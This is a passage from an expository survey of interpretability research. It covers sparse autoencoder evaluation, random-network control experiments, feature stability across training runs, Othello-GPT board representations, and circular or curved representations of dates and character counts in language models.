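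The missing S in "short" also suggests a fault in the dictionary, since ablation showed that the model was using the letter. The 113 probing tasks are less informative, because nobody has shown that Gemma has a unit for categories such as front-page headlines, and an ordinary probe can detect such a category by combining whatever correlates with it. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that even a dictionary of the model's true features might have only a mild advantage over ordinary probes. Their results are good evidence about which tool to use for classification but do not settle whether dictionary features are the model's own.

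### Finding concepts nobody specified

After these results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAE research a lower priority. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reply that the tests used SAEs for the wrong task. In concept detection, the researcher supplies the concept, and a probe has the advantage because it learns from the labels and uses the full activation, while an SAE's reconstruction has lost some of the information. They argue that SAEs are useful when the researcher is looking for an unknown concept, such as what makes people click on a headline or what a model represents while it adds two numbers. An SAE provides a long list of candidates to search, which a probe can't do because someone must propose a concept before it can be trained.

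"Unknown" here means only that the researcher could not have named the relevant concept beforehand. For example, a researcher may know what surprise is but not that it predicts clicks.

Kantamneni and colleagues' experience partly supports this reply. By looking at dictionary features, they noticed the mislabelled grammar sentences and the punctuation that distinguished AI-written text. They later found that they could have discovered both with an ordinary probe. For example, the probe for AI-written text was also most active on punctuation when run over millions of tokens of other text. But an ordinary probe gives only one direction per question, while an SAE can separate several independent influences.

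A feature can meet a lower standard to be useful for discovery than to count as representing a concept. It can lead a researcher to a true hypothesis about headlines even if the language model does not use it, because the hypothesis is about readers and can be tested on them. Absorption becomes a problem again when the hypothesis is about the model. A list of the features active during addition may omit a general concept because a narrower feature has taken its place, and a researcher who does not yet know what to look for has no labels to help them notice the omission.

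## Control experiments with random networks and repeated training

In 2009, researchers used an MRI scanner to record the brain of a dead salmon while they showed it pictures of social scenes and asked it what the people in them felt. In the standard analysis of the time, activity at some points in the salmon's brain appeared to predict the emotional situations. This happened because the analysis tested thousands of points without correcting for the number of tests. If 10,000 points contain only noise and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 500 of them will look significant.

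*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem. It calls a result a dead salmon if a full analysis returns an explanation for a system that contains no relevant mechanism. Researchers can easily build such a system by keeping a network's architecture and replacing its trained weights with random numbers. Probes, sparse autoencoders and several causal methods have all produced plausible explanations of random networks.

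A feature that looks meaningful may come from what the network learned, from patterns in the text that even an untrained network would preserve, or from the method used to find the feature. High-scoring descriptions and good matches with labels are not enough to tell which. Researchers can separate these possibilities by randomizing the network, randomizing parts of the dictionary, or retraining the dictionary from a different starting point.

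### Probes on random networks

Researchers usually compare a probe's accuracy with guessing. Méloux and colleagues compare it with the accuracy of the same kind of probe on *B* randomized copies of the network:

p = (1 + number of randomized copies that score at least as high) / (*B* + 1)

With 100 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

They first trained probes to tell positive from negative film reviews using BERT's activations, averaged over each sentence. The probes did far better than guessing at every layer, but never significantly better than probes on randomized BERTs. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the randomized copies. In a third test, they predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M, a small open model. The randomized copies kept the trained token embeddings, which are the starting vectors for each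 token. These embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variance in the coordinates. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, and the trained layers did clearly better than the random ones by the end of the network.

The first result does not show that BERT fails to represent sentiment, because even a random network can carry a trace of the word "terrible" that a probe can learn to detect. Méloux and colleagues make the same point about parts of speech, which can largely be read from the token embeddings, and recommend measuring how much the trained network adds. That amount depends on which parts researchers randomize. In the test on places, the embeddings had been trained, so the 45% reflects something the model learned, even though its layers did not compute it.

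### Dictionary features of random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of control on SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on those of versions with random weights, including the models before training. A language model then described 100 features from each SAE and used each description to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones that activated the feature.

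In many settings, the features of random models scored about as well as those of trained ones. The gap was larger in the smallest models, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores differed between a trained one-layer transformer and a random one. Scores fell almost to chance only in another control, which gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred.

Structure in the text can explain much of this. Take the three-color example, with strengths r, g and b. Multiplying a stored point by a random matrix W gives

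W(r · red + g · green + b · blue) = r · (W red) + g · (W green) + b · (W blue)

The strengths are unchanged, so a sparse mixture stays sparse even though its directions are different. Text is already sparse because any particular word is absent from most positions. In a random transformer, each token still has its own vector, which the residual stream carries forward. A dictionary feature can therefore fire only on "bridge", and "the word bridge" describes it accurately. Heap and colleagues also found that a random MLP can make its input look sparser than it was. They leave open whether this matters more than the sparsity already in the input.

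One measure did separate trained from random models. For each feature, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of its activation across tokens:

H = −Σ π(v) log₂ π(v)

Here π(v) is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token v. A feature that fires on a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. The average entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models but stayed low in random ones, because the random models' features mostly responded to one or a few tokens. The control with new vectors for every token had consistently high entropy, so high entropy suggests that the network has learned something abstract only when the feature also has an accurate description.

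The similarity may also be specific to language. A 2024 study of chess found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that useful concepts in chess, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare the way words are. They claim only that average description scores don't show SAEs finding more in trained language models than in random ones, and they leave open whether SAEs do find more.

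### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomized parts of the SAE instead. One baseline had a frozen decoder, so that its dictionary directions stayed random throughout training. Another had a frozen encoder, which left the SAE free to learn only thresholds and directions, not which patterns its features respond to. In a "soft-frozen" version, each direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. (Cosine similarity is the dot product of two directions after scaling both to length 1.)

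The table shows results for one type of SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 160 active features per token. The frozen-decoder results are for random directions drawn to vary in the same way as the model's activations.

| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.852 | 0.785 | 0.570 | 0.475 |
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.721 | 0.659 | 0.692 | 0.638 |
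| Detecting a concept with five features | 0.849 | 0.723 | 0.797 | 0.731 |
| Editing a fact | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.554 | 0.641 |

In the editing test, researchers copy feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The model's output should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. On automated description scores, the soft-frozen SAE reached 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good results on these tests are not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

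The trained SAEs still had advantages over the baselines. Across two models, three layers and several designs, they explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They were significantly better at single-feature detection in 21 of 30 comparisons and at editing in 20 of 30. The closest baseline varies by test, and none matches the trained SAE on every test in the table.

Some of the baselines' successes are also less surprising than they look. A feature's description score depends on when the feature fires, which the encoder determines, and two of the baselines had a fully trainable encoder. When the encoder was frozen, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. The editing score averages the success rates for changing the target fact and for leaving other facts unchanged. An edit that did nothing would therefore score about 0.5, close to the frozen decoder's 0.554.

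The soft-frozen decoder is not really random either, because its 0.8 limit leaves room for considerable learning. A direction can have a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and 0.6 with a perpendicular target, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues argue that the decoder is very unlikely to align with real features, because a random starting direction almost never lies within the 0.8 limit of a given feature, but a direction can reach a similarity of 0.6 without starting that close. Tightening the limit to 0.95 still allows a similarity of 0.31 with the target, and the editing score then fell only to 0.681.

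Even so, the tests separate good dictionaries from handicapped ones too weakly for researchers to learn much about a single feature. Suppose that a feature has a 50% chance of being genuine, and that 90% of genuine features and 87% of artifacts pass some test. Passing raises that chance from 50% to 0.90/(0.90 + 0.87), or about 51%. This is almost no evidence for the feature, but it isn't evidence against it either. Showing that the features are unreal would require a test that real features pass and these features fail. Korznikov and colleagues accordingly call their results a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves.

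### Knockoff tests for individual features

A researcher who searches thousands of features for one that tracks sentiment faces the salmon's original problem, because some will seem to track it by luck. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addresses this with knockoffs, a method from statistics. The method generates an artificial copy of each feature that has the same correlations with the other features but no connection of its own to the labels. A classifier then learns to predict the labels from the originals and the copies together. For feature *j*, the test computes

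Wⱼ = |weight on feature *j*| − |weight on its copy|

A feature with no connection to the labels is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it. The number of strongly negative values therefore estimates how many of the strongly positive ones are due to luck. The test selects every feature with W of at least *t*, where *t* is the smallest threshold for which

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −*t*) / (number of features with W ≥ *t*) ≤ 0.1

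Enkhbayar applied this test to the 512 most active of 32,768 dictionary features in Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews. The test selected 129 features at a threshold of 0.158. At most 11 features can have scored below their copies by that margin, since 12/129 is 0.093 and 13/129 is just over 0.1.

The method controls the false discovery rate, which is the average share of false selections, so the share in any particular list could be higher than 10%. The guarantee also requires the copies to match the features' distribution. Enkhbayar draws the copies from a normal distribution, but dictionary features are never negative and are often exactly zero, so the 10% figure is approximate.

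In this test, a feature is "real" if it carries information about sentiment that the other features do not. Enkhbayar describes the remaining 75% of features as noise or spurious patterns, but a feature for legal citations would also fail, as would one that duplicates another sentiment feature. Passing the test does not show that training created the feature, because probes could also read sentiment from randomized BERTs. Knockoffs protect against chance findings in the search, but not against the other two sources of false meaning.

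### Matching features between training runs

An SAE starts from random weights, and a different start can lead to a different dictionary even on the same activations. To compare two dictionaries, researchers first have to decide which features correspond, because the order of the entries is arbitrary. Suppose that dictionaries A and B have two features each, with these cosine similarities:

| | B₁ | B₂ |
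|---|---|---|
| A₁ | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| A₂ | 0.85 | 0.10 |

Both features in A are most similar to B₁, but a one-to-one assignment can use B₁ only once. Pairing A₁ with B₁ leaves A₂ with B₂, for a total of 1.00. Pairing A₁ with B₂ and A₂ with B₁ gives 1.65, which is better. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best assignment for large dictionaries without trying every possibility.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used this algorithm to compare SAEs that were trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. They matched the encoder weights and the decoder directions separately, and counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same counterpart with a similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs on Pythia-160M, each with about 33,000 features, shared 42% of them. SAEs on Llama 3 8B with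 131,000 features shared 30%. Among nine Pythia SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the other eight.

Features that recurred in more runs had higher description scores on average, but some that did not recur were easy to describe. One, whose description scored 0.865, fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its assigned counterpart in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and a much vaguer description. A single run can therefore miss interpretable features that another run finds.

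The share of features that recur across training runs depends on how researchers train the SAE. Paulo and Belrose found that this share falls as dictionaries grow and rises with longer training, and that SAEs trained with an L1 penalty are more consistent than those trained with the top-k rule. Barez and colleagues note that often fewer than half of the features recur, and recommend reporting stability alongside reconstruction loss.

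More training data also helps, even when most scores hardly change. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples of activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one design on Gemma-2-2B, the share of features that strictly matched the reference rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. Description scores, however, did not consistently improve with more data. Even the SAEs trained on 5 million tokens preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the reference did, so two SAEs can perform similarly on this measure with almost no features in common.

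Ghosh and colleagues also prove that the features converge as data increases if several conditions hold. Training has to find the best solution for its data, and that solution has to be unique apart from the order of the features. Adding data does not guarantee either of these.

### Subspaces that recur when features do not

A feature may fail to recur because the second dictionary lacks the information, or because it divides the same information differently. Any two non-parallel directions in a plane are enough to describe every point in it, so two SAEs could recover the same plane without sharing any directions.

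Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found evidence that this happens. They trained 96 top-k SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 and estimated the probability that each feature would have a similar counterpart in another run. About 52% of features were stable, recurring in at least 95% of runs, while about 10% were unstable, recurring in at most 5%. With much longer training, the unstable share leveled off at about 8%.

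Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The researchers removed more unstable features because those fire less often. Unstable features also tended to respond to spelling and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features.

Individual unstable features did not recur across runs, but the unstable features in each run together covered nearly the same subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this can happen using artificial data generated from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the directions confined to a single plane. The other 80 recurred in nearly every SAE, but those in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. All 100 were real features of the data, so a feature that fails to recur can still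 be real.

The GPT-2 result is less clear-cut than the example because the unstable features effectively occupied about 60% of the available dimensions, far more than a plane. Agreement on such a large subspace is weak evidence about which features lie inside it.

Recurrence across training runs also distinguished trained from random networks. A much smaller share of features was stable in SAEs trained on a randomly initialized GPT-2, even though descriptions of those features could still score well. But a stable feature can be a by-product of the method. If the sparsity rule favors a "yellow" feature, or one that absorbs part of a more general feature, it may do so in every run. In the GPT-2 tests, L1 SAEs had almost no unstable features, but they explained less of the variance than top-k SAEs.

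In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) compared dictionaries from different language models. Each model has its own coordinates, so feature directions cannot be matched directly. The researchers instead paired features that fired on the same tokens and tested whether the paired features had similar positions relative to one another. In middle layers, these positions were much more similar than those of randomly paired features. The researchers kept only pairs that shared a keyword among their top tokens, and they dropped pairs for punctuation and spaces, which had lowered the scores. The result therefore applies to the more recognizable features in each dictionary.

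### Whether dictionaries contain canonical units

Many researchers hoped that a large enough SAE would find a network's true features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones).

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is complete by adding a feature from a larger SAE to a smaller one, a technique called stitching. If the reconstruction improves, the feature adds information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE already has that information, and the combined dictionary counts it twice. The paper reports both kinds of feature among SAEs on GPT-2 with 768 to 98,304 entries, so the smaller dictionaries were incomplete.

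To test whether an SAE's features are atomic, researchers trained a second SAE on the dictionary directions of the first. It broke a feature for "Einstein" into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The sparsity rule can produce such combined features because they reduce the number of features needed to represent an input. For example, a dictionary with separate features for three colors and three shapes needs two features to represent a blue square, while a dictionary with a feature for each of the nine combinations needs only one.

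The "Einstein" result shows that the Einstein direction has a sparse description in terms of other directions, but not that the network builds Einstein from those parts. Which parts the second SAE finds also depends on its size and sparsity settings. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist. They recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

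### A theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that atomic features may exist even though SAEs of different sizes disagree. They start from a strong form of the linear representation hypothesis. Every text x has a representation

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

where the *a*'s are fixed directions, the *z*'s are strengths that are never negative, and at most *K* of them are above zero for any text. The directions must also be different enough that sparse mixtures of them cannot be confused.

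They prove that if the texts are varied enough, no other dictionary can describe every text exactly with a lower maximum number of active features, and any exact dictionary with fewer entries must use at least 2*K* features for some text.

The condition about variety requires features to occur in all combinations, with strengths that vary independently. The yellow feature was possible because red and green were always fully on or off. If their strengths varied separately, one yellow direction could not reproduce every mixture. The blue-square dictionary also relies on combinations whose parts do not vary independently. The dispute over canonical units therefore depends largely on whether language models meet this condition.

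The theory also explains why real SAEs might disagree. If an SAE has too few entries but a suitable sparsity setting, it should approximately recover the most common features in its training data, and a larger SAE should add rarer features. Peng and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. Their SAEs had 512 to 131,072 features.

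Many features of a small SAE should also appear in all larger ones, and about 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 features did. SAEs trained on different collections of text should share features that are common in both collections. In pairwise comparisons of five collections, 26% to 59% of features matched, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation.

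The third prediction is that a general feature that splits as the dictionary grows will return once the dictionary is large enough to hold both it and the narrower features. In hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species, every level was easiest to find in the largest or second-largest SAE. Some general features became harder to find at intermediate sizes and then returned.

These results are evidence against the view that larger dictionaries only divide concepts more finely. They do not show that the features reflect what the model learned, because common patterns in text could also make features persist across dictionary sizes. Peng and colleagues also tested only vectors that summarize whole texts, and the activations that a language model computes for each token may not have the same structure.

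## Tasks whose true variables are known

Researchers who study language models often cannot tell whether a dictionary is poor or their labels are unsuitable. Board games remove much of this uncertainty, because a short program can compute the position after any sequence of moves. Researchers train small transformers on game records and compare their activations with the true position.

### Othello from move lists alone

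Othello is played on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the center. Each move must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change color. A list of moves shows where the players placed discs but not their current colors.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in games of Othello. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves and another from about 112,000 championship games. Each move was a single token, and the model received neither a board nor any rules. The top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time for the version trained on random games, 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorization, the researchers trained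 another version without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02% on test sequences it had never seen.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified more than 20% of squares, not much better than on a random network. Probes with a hidden layer misclassified only 1.7% at the best layer, compared with 26.2% at the same layer of the random network.

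To find out whether the model used this information, Li and colleagues edited the activations until the probe reported a different state for one square. They then compared the model's top *N* predictions with the *N* legal moves on the edited board and counted the errors. The model averaged 0.12 errors after the edit, while its original predictions averaged 2.68 against the same board. The edits also worked for boards that no legal game can reach, with 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. Memorized sequences cannot easily explain this, because no training game contained such a board.

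These edits come unusually close to meeting all three of Harding's criteria. The activations carry information about the board, and the model's predictions depend on that information. After an edit, the activations also misrepresent the game in progress, and the model predicts moves that would be legal only on the edited board.

### "Mine" and "yours" instead of black and white

Linear probes failed because researchers had trained them to predict the wrong property, whether a disc was black or white. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead trained linear probes to predict whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). These probes were 99.6% accurate, compared with 75.0% for linear probes trained on color.

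The labels matter so much because a disc's color depends on the product of two variables. Let *m* be +1 if a disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and let *t* be +1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. The disc is black exactly when *m* × *t* = +1. No weighted sum of *m* and *t* can separate the two colors, because the value of *m* that indicates black on one turn indicates white on the next. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product, which is why the earlier nonlinear probes succeeded.

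The new directions also made editing simpler. Adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream changed the predicted moves with an average of 0.10 errors, about as well as the more complicated edits. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc gave 0.02 errors. Nanda and colleagues also found that some attention heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, which suggests that the model computes the board in terms of "mine" and "yours".

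The result holds for more than one architecture. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including versions of Mistral and Qwen2.5, on Othello. They matched activations to board features with up to 99% accuracy, without using labelled pairs, and found that the models had learned similar features.

### How much of the board a dictionary recovers

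Researchers can also use known board states to test sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained more than 500 SAEs each on Othello-GPT and a similar model that had learned chess from 16 million human games. They listed every combination of a piece and a square, such as "knight on f3", which gave 768 properties for chess and 128 for Othello.

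Their first score, coverage, measures how well single features match single properties. For each property, they find the feature and activation threshold with the highest F1 score, then average these scores over all properties. Their second score, board reconstruction, measures how well the features together determine the board position. Using one set of games, they select the features that have a precision of at least 0.95 for some property. On new games, they mark a property as present whenever one of its selected features fires, then compute the F1 score of the resulting board.

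| | Best SAE, random network | Best SAE, trained network | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Reconstruction can be high while coverage is low because several narrow features can each detect part of a property. Suppose four features each detect a different quarter of the positions with a knight on f3 and never fire otherwise. Each has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, so its F1 score is only 0.4. Together they detect every such knight, so the dictionary contains the information even though no single feature means "knight on f3".

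The random network also does far worse here than random networks did on automated descriptions of text features, where responding to single words was enough. The state of a square depends on the whole sequence of moves, and a random network does not combine the moves correctly.

SAEs that do equally well on the usual measures can differ on these scores. SAEs with 8,192 features recovered more of the board than SAEs with 4,096, even though both did equally well on sparsity and on preserving the model's predictions. The scores also depend on the SAE's design. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) compared eight types of SAE on Othello-GPT. Although all had roughly 220 active features per activation, their reconstruction scores ranged from 0.464 to 0.938.

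Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the properties themselves. A feature for a useful pattern outside their list would not raise the coverage score. But the linear probes can read piece positions from the activations, so the missing coverage is at least partly due to the dictionaries.

### Local rules

A person can follow a game of Othello by updating the board after every move. Othello-GPT has too few layers to do this, with eight layers for games of up to 60 moves, so it has to compute the current board from many earlier moves in parallel.

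Researchers who traced this computation found that much of it consists of rules for small parts of the board. One neuron in the second layer fires when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, and it pushes the representation of B4, C4 and D4 toward "theirs". The rule doesn't apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board, and later layers have to correct it when it is wrong, as it sometimes is. Cao and colleagues also summarize a study by Aditya Singh and others, who described neurons as logical rules about squares. The neurons that detect whether a move would trap discs were concentrated in layers 5 and 6.

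The model does not always need the full board either. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, all legal moves were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the one at which all 64 squares could be read correctly. This became more common toward the end. When few squares are empty, a simple rule about a square's neighbors may be enough. But editing the model's representation of the board still changed the predictions in late positions, with an average of only 0.112 errors, so the model seems to combine the board with shortcuts.

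A patchwork of rules can still produce a representation of the board, but it affects how far we can trust the name "theirs". If the rules fail on some unusual pattern, the state might mean "theirs, or this unusual pattern", which is the disjunction problem again. Cao and colleagues had the model generate 1,000 games by sampling its own moves. Every move was legal in 885 of them, so the patchwork usually produces legal moves.

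### Reaching the same board in two ways

If a model's predictions depend only on the board position, two move sequences that reach the same position should lead to the same predictions. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents two tests based on this idea that need only the model's outputs.

The compression test takes two sequences that lead to the same board and looks for a continuation that the model accepts after one but rejects after the other. Any such difference is an error, because the same moves are legal in both cases. The distinction test takes two equally long games that lead to different boards, looks for continuations that are legal on only one board, and checks whether the model accepts them only there. There are too many continuations to try them all, so both tests use samples.

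According to a summary by Cao and colleagues, the version of Othello-GPT trained on random games treats a board as the same state regardless of which moves led to it, but the version trained on championship games does not. The championship version accepts a move after one opening and rejects the same move after a different opening that leads to the same position. When the researchers replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal moves, it went on to produce mostly invalid games.

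Cao and colleagues conclude that a model can have memorized patterns even when its predictions are legal and board probes are accurate. The championship version is an imperfect example, because nonlinear probes were wrong on 9.4% of its squares in the original study. It was also trained on far fewer games, so the comparison does not show whether it failed because experts play a narrow range of moves or because it had too little data. Still, testing a probe only on ordinary championship games would not reveal the failure on unusual ones.

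### Days and months on a circle

Each square in Othello has a few possible states, which fit well with separate directions. Days of the week have a different structure. If Monday to Sunday lay in order along one direction, Sunday and Monday would be at opposite ends. A circle keeps neighboring days together. Numbering Monday as 0 and Sunday as 6, day *k* can lie at the point

(cos(360° × *k*/7), sin(360° × *k*/7))

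Moving forward by a number of days is then a rotation. Friday is day 4, at about 206 degrees. Adding three days rotates it by about another 154 degrees, to 360 degrees, which is Monday. The rotation gives the remainder after dividing 4 + 3 by 7 without a separate step for starting a new week.

Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, used SAEs to find circular representations of days and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They also reported that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to answer modular arithmetic questions about days and months, and that positions on the circles represent time as continuous.

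Later work disputes the interpretation on two points, the first of which is how the model calculates. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B on questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February. It has a circle of months at the word "August", but it does not appear to rotate around that circle to get the answer.

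The main evidence came from copying activations between prompts. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied in the other direction, from the question about August into an addition problem, it tended to output 14 or, oddly, 114, and never a month. The copied activations also distinguished sums of 9 and 21, although both correspond to September. A calculation that only rotated around a circle of twelve months would have lost this difference.

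The sum lies on circles, but their periods are 2, 5, 10 and other numbers suited to ordinary decimal addition. The circle with period 10 represents the last digit, so 4 and 14 share a position. The model uses the same 28 neurons in one layer for months, weekdays, hours and plain addition.

This does not necessarily contradict everything Engels and colleagues found, even apart from the difference in models. If the circle at "August" identifies the starting month, moving a point on it should change the answer even if the model does the addition elsewhere. An intervention can therefore show that the model uses a representation without showing that it uses the representation's shape to do the calculation.

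The second dispute is about whether the space between the named days on the weekday ring represents anything. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) examines how sensitive models are to movements around the ring and which parts of it their activations occupy. It finds little evidence that the arcs between days represent meaningful intermediate states, and favors seven separate spokes over a continuous ring. One can draw a smooth circle through any seven suitably placed points, so the circle alone does not show that a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday means anything.

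Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, tested how useful the decimal circles are by making them more nearly circular. They trained small additions to Llama-3.1-8B's weights so that its representations of the starting month and the number of months to add lay closer to ideal circles, without training the model on the answers. Accuracy on a wide range of month questions rose from 36.3% to 73.3%, slightly above the 71.9% reached by ordinary training on the answers.

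However, copying only the improved circles into the original model raised accuracy to just 37.3%. Copying the 16 directions in which the two models' activations differed most recovered most of the improvement. Training the model to form cleaner circles improved its answers, but it must therefore have done so partly by changing something besides the circles.

### Counting characters along a curve

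The number of characters so far in a line of text is another variable that researchers can compute exactly. In text wrapped to a fixed width, such as old emails, a model has to predict where each line ends. It receives only tokens, so it must learn how many characters each one contains.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published in October 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, decides when to start a new line in text of fixed width. In one prompt, the width is 50 characters and the current line has reached 42. Adding a space and the word "tin" would bring the line to 46, so the word fits. Adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line.

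A linear probe predicted the number of characters so far, accounting for 98.5% of the variance. The average activations for each count from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of the variance in these averages. A linear probe can predict the count from a curve that generally moves forward in some direction, even if most of the curve's shape lies in others, so the probe's accuracy doesn't show that the count is represented only by the strength of a single direction.

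The model uses this curve to predict line breaks. Removing the six-dimensional space increased the loss mainly where the next token was a line break. When the researchers replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the average for another count, the model's prediction of a line break changed accordingly. They also found "visual illusions", sequences of characters that disrupt the counting mechanism. These are plausible cases of misrepresentation, since the true length of the line is known.

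The model decides when to break a line by comparing the current count with the width of earlier lines. Attention heads make this comparison using dot products. A head computes a query vector from the current token and a key vector from each earlier token, and attends most to the token whose key has the largest dot product with the query. Here the key comes from an earlier line break, whose activation represents the width of the line it ended.

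A simplified version with a circle shows how the comparison works. Suppose count *i* lies at angle *iθ* and width *k* at angle *kθ*, where *θ* is a small fixed angle. If the head rotates the counts forward by five steps, the dot product becomes

score = cos((*i* + 5 − *k*)*θ*)

The dot product is largest when *i* = *k* − 5, or five characters before the end of the line. The same head works for any width within the range. This comparison is useful because the count and the width are each stored in more than one dimension. If each were stored as a single number, the dot product would just multiply them, and the result would keep growing instead of peaking near the boundary.

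Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do the equivalent on the real curves. Before a head transforms them, the directions for counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Afterwards, the similarity reaches nearly 1 when the count is slightly smaller than the width. One head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but the combined outputs of several heads with different offsets can distinguish the two.

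The model then represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a single flat boundary can separate words that fit on the line from words that do not. On real text, such a boundary predicted line breaks with an AUC of 0.91.

### Why a dictionary tiles a curve

Gurnee and colleagues first noticed the curve through dictionary features. Ten features represented the character count, each over its own range. One fired at roughly 35 to 55 characters and another at 45 to 65, and the ranges became wider as the count grew. Usually two or three were active at once. Together the ten features reconstructed the whole curve well, although no single feature tracked the count over its full range.

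The sparsity penalty encourages an SAE to split a circle into many directions. With a circle of radius 1 and four evenly spaced directions of length 1, a point halfway between two neighboring directions needs both at a strength of 0.71, for an L1 penalty of 1.41λ. With ten directions, it needs each at about 0.53, for a penalty of 1.05λ. Adding more directions can lower the penalty further, even though the circle has not changed.

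Each of these features can pass the usual tests. The description "35 to 55 characters into the line" predicts when one of them fires, and labelled examples confirm it, but the model need not treat 35 or 55 as special values. The uniqueness result of Peng and colleagues does not rule this out, because it assumes that features occur in every combination, and a line cannot be both 40 and 120 characters long.

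Neither description is wrong. The researchers used the ten features to find the curve. They had made little progress with probes earlier because they had chosen quantities the model does not represent cleanly. The curve explained the comparison with line width more simply than a long list of feature interactions. Gurnee and colleagues call the added difficulty of dealing with so many small pieces a "complexity tax".

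Different SAE designs also suit different shapes. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that each design restricts the regions in which its features can fire. A feature in a standard ReLU SAE fires on one side of a flat boundary, so it cannot single out a concept whose activations are surrounded by those of other concepts. A top-k SAE can draw more flexible boundaries, but it uses the same number of features for every activation, so it fits poorly when one concept needs a single direction and another needs several dimensions.

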